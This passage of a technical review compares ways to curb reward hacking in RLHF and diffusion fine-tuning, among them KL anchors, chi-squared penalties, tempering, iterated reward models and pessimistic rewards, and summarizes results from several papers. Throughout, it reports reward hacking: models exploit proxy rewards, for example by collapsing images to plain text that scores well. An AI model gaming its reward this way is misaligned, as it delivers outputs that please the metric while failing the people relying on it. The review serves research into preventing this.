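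Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive the same accumulation for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, CRD, fits the reward with the log-ratio between the current model and a moving reference. It subtracts the group average from each, so the unknown normalizer cancels. The reference is a running average of past weights, which slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it.

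In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was fine-tuned to render requested text, with the accuracy of a text-recognition program as the reward. When the reference model followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on text recognition but left out the rest of what the prompt described.

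CRD therefore adds a second penalty for distance from the pretrained model. This is roughly the two-anchor scheme described earlier, where the fixed anchor makes training converge to a finite tilt. The next table compares text accuracy with two measures of human preference that were not part of the reward. DiffusionNFT and AWM are related methods that also use a moving reference. Guidance is a standard technique for making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely.

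| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| AWM, no guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 0.203 |
| AWM, with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.283 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |

DiffusionNFT and AWM without guidance show clear reward hacking, even at the early checkpoints Zhu and colleagues reported, where it was less severe. But AWM with guidance beat CRD on all three measures, though Zhu and colleagues note that its images looked over-saturated, so a fixed anchor is not the only way to prevent reward hacking. CRD's fixed anchor is the pretrained model with guidance, so part of its benefit may come from learning to imitate guidance. Varying the strength of the fixed penalty within CRD gives cleaner evidence. A stronger penalty generally produced better-looking images but slowed learning. Adding the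 penalty to DiffusionNFT also reduced the hacking. In both tests, Zhu and colleagues judged image quality mainly by looking at examples.

Moving the reference does not always lead to visible hacking within a real training run. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reset the reference whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. It applied the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy scores were suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also gave extra weight to good images that differed from the rest of their group. The table shows results for the same diffusion model on text rendering after 600 steps and on composing several objects after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is another measure of human preference.

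| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3, text task | Composition score | HPSv3, composition task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Fixed anchor | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept most of the image quality while learning about as fast as training without a penalty. Its two extra reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetics score, supplied information about quality that the proxy lacked, so this result does not show that resets are safe on their own. The paper also lists both among its supposedly unseen measures, which makes HPSv3 the fairer test. On the composition task, GARDO lowered the HPSv3 score below the pretrained model's, whereas the fixed anchor raised it.

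### Retraining the reward model each round

The calculation of the accumulated tilt assumes that the reward stays the same. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model before each round, so raters can see the exploits that the policy learned in the last round.

In theory, this should correct a policy quickly, even with a moving anchor. In the running example with β = 1, three resets raise C to 55% of responses. If raters then see C and the new reward model correctly scores it at −2, one more reset cuts it to 6%. Another cuts it to 0.3%, and the policy then gives B 98% of the time, a rate that no fixed penalty could achieve with the original proxy.

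Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, and their trained models did not recover so easily. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

When every round restarted from the base model, iteration clearly helped. In the first round, true reward collapsed, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging several reward models gave little benefit over using the latest one, at least at the smaller size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization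 remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the last policy was much less successful: the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong. Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy. A policy that almost always gives the exploited kind of response rarely samples anything better, so a corrected reward model has little to reinforce. The exact calculation for C avoids this problem because it updates every response's probability, whether or not the policy would sample it.

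The penalty played little part in these results because Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, the same very weak penalty as in the NVIDIA team's training. Restarting from the base model helped mainly by discarding the exploits the previous policy had learned, but it also discarded that policy's real improvements. No one has tested how a strong penalty would change the comparison in this setup.

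## Would another regularizer or anchor give a safer target?

Another regularizer or anchor sometimes gives a safer target. A chi-squared penalty is safer than KL when the reward model's large errors are confined to rare responses, because its target reweights the base model linearly in reward instead of exponentially. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power before tilting can have a similar effect. Methods that penalize only suspicious responses can do better if they identify the right ones, but their targets are worse than the KL target when they miss an error. None of these changes reliably removes an exploit that the base model already uses often.

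### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence appeared earlier as a side effect of the Kimi-style loss:

χ²(π‖π_base) = Σ π_base(y)·(π(y)/π_base(y) − 1)².

Suppose training maximizes E[U] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_base). As in the KL derivation, the derivative must equal the same constant μ for every response that the optimum uses:

U(y) − β·(π(y)/π_base(y) − 1) = μ.

Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_base(y)·(1 + (U(y) − μ)/β).

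Where the right side is negative, the response gets zero probability. As long as no response is cut to zero this way, μ is the base model's average reward. If rewards span a range R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with 485 million under KL.

The table uses the running example, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. The same β does not give the two penalties the same strength, so the last row shows the KL target with the same proxy reward as the second chi-squared target.

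| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.489 | 0.508 | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 2.05 | −0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 0.33 | 0.066 | 0.925 | 0.009 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| KL | 0.53 | 0.239 | 0.666 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Because the target is linear in 1/β, so is average true reward, until some response reaches zero:

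E[V] = base-model average + Cov(U, V)/β,

with the covariance taken under the base model. Under KL this covariance predicts only the effect of a small tilt, but here it stays valid. True reward in the example climbs to 0.97 at β = 0.30, where A disappears. Below that C grows at B's expense, and at β = 0.002 the target always gives C.

Chi-squared penalties also handle heavy tails better. The gain in proxy reward is the base model's average of (π/π_base − 1)·(U − mean), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

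gain in proxy reward ≤ √(Var(U)·χ²).

This inequality requires only a finite variance. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained 15 units of reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats by raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%. That policy's chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The reward variance in that example is 0.75, so any policy that gains 15 units has a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The same inequality, with Var(V) in place of Var(U), limits how far true reward can fall.

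The chi-squared target improves more slowly when the reward is right. If C deserved its score of 3, the KL target at β = 0.33 would have more than twice the expected reward of the chi-squared target. For the target to produce C half the time, β must be 0.34 under KL and about 0.004 under chi-squared.

### Learning from limited preference data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a preference-training method, χPO, on this penalty. They add an ordinary KL term of the same weight so that no response's probability reaches zero, then solve for the reward as DPO does. The resulting loss is the same as DPO's, except that it replaces log z with z + log z, where z is π/π_ref, and clips extreme values.

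They argue for chi-squared because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses is ε², its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). In the running example, the only error is 5 units on C, so ε² is 0.025. For a policy that always gives C, 1 + χ² is 1000, so the bound is √(1000 × 0.025) = 5, which equals the actual error.

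The main theorem shows that, given n preference comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of that of any other policy π\* by at most an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²(π\*‖π_ref))/n). The bound depends on how well π_ref covers π\* alone, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model able to represent the target. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on the choice of π\*.

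One example shows how DPO and χPO differ. A common response has base probability 0.5 and true reward 0.5. Two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All other responses have reward 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then swap their rewards. If it does, at β = 0.1 DPO's target would produce the rare response with no true reward about 60% of the time, and χPO's about 3%. Raising β enough to prevent this in DPO keeps its target too close to the base model to match the common response's reward.

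The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO tolerates poor settings far better, but part of this is built in, because it adds a second penalty at the same β. With the best settings for each, the two methods are within the margin of error.

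### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reach the same penalty by a different argument in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy, and they count a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

Their bound follows from the inequality above. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with true reward. Limiting how much this error can grow gives

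gain in V/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·(gain in U/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Training can maximize the right side without access to true reward. If it becomes positive, true reward has improved.

The correlation in the running example is 0.94. For the chi-squared target at β = 0.33, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, and the actual gain is 0.61. For the KL target at the same β, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.01, and the actual loss is 0.99.

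For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each situation instead of their choices within each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and still push glucose far outside the healthy range, so a penalty on individual choices can stay small even when the harm is large.

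The next table shows median true reward in five environments, using the best penalty weight for each method. The visit columns report the better result from two ways of counting visits. In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and visits and choices coincide.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
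| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For insulin and pandemic policy, the quantity the penalty measures matters much more than the divergence it uses. The RLHF advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. Choosing the best weight requires the true reward, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning.

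### Raising the base model to a power

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues change the anchor instead of the divergence. Their target is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^α·exp(U(y)/β).

This is the ordinary tilted policy for a base model whose probabilities are raised to the power α and rescaled. An α above 1 sharpens the base model, an α between 0 and 1 flattens it, and α = 0 removes it. Adding β·(α − 1)·log π_base(y) to the reward and keeping the usual KL penalty gives the same target.

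With α = 2 and β = 0.33, the running example's target gives B 78% of the time and C only 0.35%, because squaring the base probabilities makes C's disadvantage much larger. With α = 5 and β = 0.11, the target gives B 99% of the time, which adjusting β alone cannot achieve. Sharpening helps here because the bad response, C, is much rarer than the good one, B. If the best response were the rare one, sharpening would suppress it just as strongly.

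Wang and colleagues choose the two weights using 200 questions with known answers. In one test, they paired a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answering multiple-choice science questions with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they varied. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either one alone. Calibration gave the base model almost no weight when the proxy was accurate and reversed the proxy's sign when the proxy was less than about 40% accurate, roughly the level of random guessing.

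A second test combined the likelihoods of four language models to score answers to grade-school math problems. With Gemma-3-1B generating the candidate answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.1%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N. Most of the weight went to the much stronger Phi-3.5-mini, so the result is mainly evidence that a better judge helps. Both tests reweight answers at inference time without training a policy toward the new target.

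### Penalizing only uncertain responses

GARDO, the method for image generators described earlier, applies the KL penalty only to images whose proxy scores look suspiciously high. To find them, He and colleagues compute the share of the batch that the proxy ranks below each image, then subtract the average share that two other reward models rank below it.

If the set of penalized responses stays fixed, the exact target is easy to derive. Responses outside it have no penalty, so only the highest-scoring of them survives. If its reward is U₀, a penalized response has probability

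π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((U(y) − U₀)/β − 1),

as long as these probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose the method penalizes only C. At β = 1 the target then gives C 0.3% of the time and B the rest, so it drops A while restraining the error. But GARDO also resets its reference. Each reset at β = 1 would multiply C's probability by e, and after seven rounds the policy would always give C. For this example, only β above 2 would make C rarer with every reset.

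GARDO's experiments do not isolate the selective penalty. Without the bonus for diverse images, the HPSv3 preference score was 9.22 on text rendering and 8.61 on composition, compared with 9.75 and 9.27 for the full method, so selective anchoring and resets account for only part of the preserved quality. They may still help exploration. After training on images with one to nine objects, the full method drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with a fixed anchor at the same β of 0.04.

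### Lowering the reward for unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic methods subtract from the reward where it may be unreliable. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, first train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short vector. Training rewards the vector for predicting human preferences and penalizes it for carrying other information about the response. They then measure the vector's Mahalanobis distance from those of the starting model's responses, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where those responses vary little. The policy maximizes

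E[U(y) − γ·distance(y)],

where γ sets the size of the deduction. This objective has no KL term, so its exact target gives only the responses with the highest adjusted score.

The cleanest test compares the distance penalty with a KL penalty, using InfoRM for both. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table shows how often the distance penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness: won | Lost | Harmlessness: won | Lost |
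|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4% | 16.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

The advantage is large for helpfulness and small for harmlessness, where reward hacking was more common. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the policy move further on prompts where the reward was already adequate.

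Miao and colleagues also report that responses GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were consistently outliers among InfoRM's vectors, but not reliably among those of a standard reward model. The share of outliers rose sharply when hacking began, so it could serve as a signal to stop training. However, GPT-4 looked for known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition, so the result is weaker evidence about exploits that nobody has described yet.

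### Rehearsing the base model's correct answers

*The Choice of Divergence*, published at ICLR 2026, addresses the loss of diversity in reasoning models. Its method, DPH-RL, samples eight answers per prompt from the base model before training and separates the prompts the model usually answers correctly from the rest. For the prompts it usually answers correctly, training ignores reward and minimizes a divergence from the base model, using saved correct answers. For the rest, training maximizes reward without a divergence penalty. The divergence is either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, which is symmetric.

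The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. Pass@16 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Bird resembles the training data, Spider is a different query benchmark, and the last column averages multi-attempt scores on mathematics, which was not part of training.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
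|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

DPH-RL almost eliminates the losses in mathematics, but Pass@16 on both query benchmarks stays below the base model's. The paper attributes the improvement to the divergence, but it may instead come from the absence of a reward competing with the penalty on mastered prompts. With forward KL, the exact target on those prompts is the base model conditioned on being right, which keeps every correct answer in its original proportion. This is compatible with the earlier result that forward KL still concentrates the policy when a reward opposes it. Applying the usual KL to the same prompts, again without a reward, would distinguish between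 the two explanations.

### Undetected errors and common exploits

The proposals differ most when the uncertainty estimate doesn't flag the overrated response. The table shows C's probability in the running example at β = 0.33, with and without the flag. The method in the last row has no KL penalty and subtracts 2.5 from a flagged response's reward.

| Target | C, if flagged | C, if missed |
|---|---|---|
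| Ordinary KL | 55% | 55% |
| Chi-squared | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Base model squared, then tilted | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| KL on flagged responses only, no resets | 15% | 100% |
| Reward lowered when flagged | 0% | 100% |

Chi-squared regularization and tempering respond to how rare C is, so they need no estimate of where the reward is wrong. They lose this advantage if developers tune them on data that lacks C. On such data, the proxy and true reward would correlate perfectly, so Laidlaw and colleagues' formula would set the penalty weight to zero, and calibration could remove the base model from a tempered target. Pessimistic methods have a related weakness. InfoRM computes the reward and the distance from the same vector, so both can miss a flaw that the vector omits. DPH-RL has no penalty on its harder prompts, so nothing there would offset a checker's mistakes.

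An exploit that the base model already produces often is even harder to prevent. In the earlier example, the exploit earns a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.05. If 1% of base responses use the exploit, it appears in 99.6% of responses under the KL target but only 11% under the chi-squared target. If 10% of base responses use it, it appears in practically all responses under both targets. Tempering can make the problem worse, because raising probabilities to a power favors short stock phrases, including evasive ones. A distance penalty counts the exploit as familiar, and rehearsal preserves it wherever the checker accepts it.

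Adding a second anchor that rarely uses the exploit may not be enough to make the target safe. If the second anchor uses the exploit in 0.1% of responses and has equal weight with the base model, the KL target still uses it in about 98.6% of responses. To prevent this, the second anchor would have to exclude the exploit almost completely, or developers would have to correct the reward.
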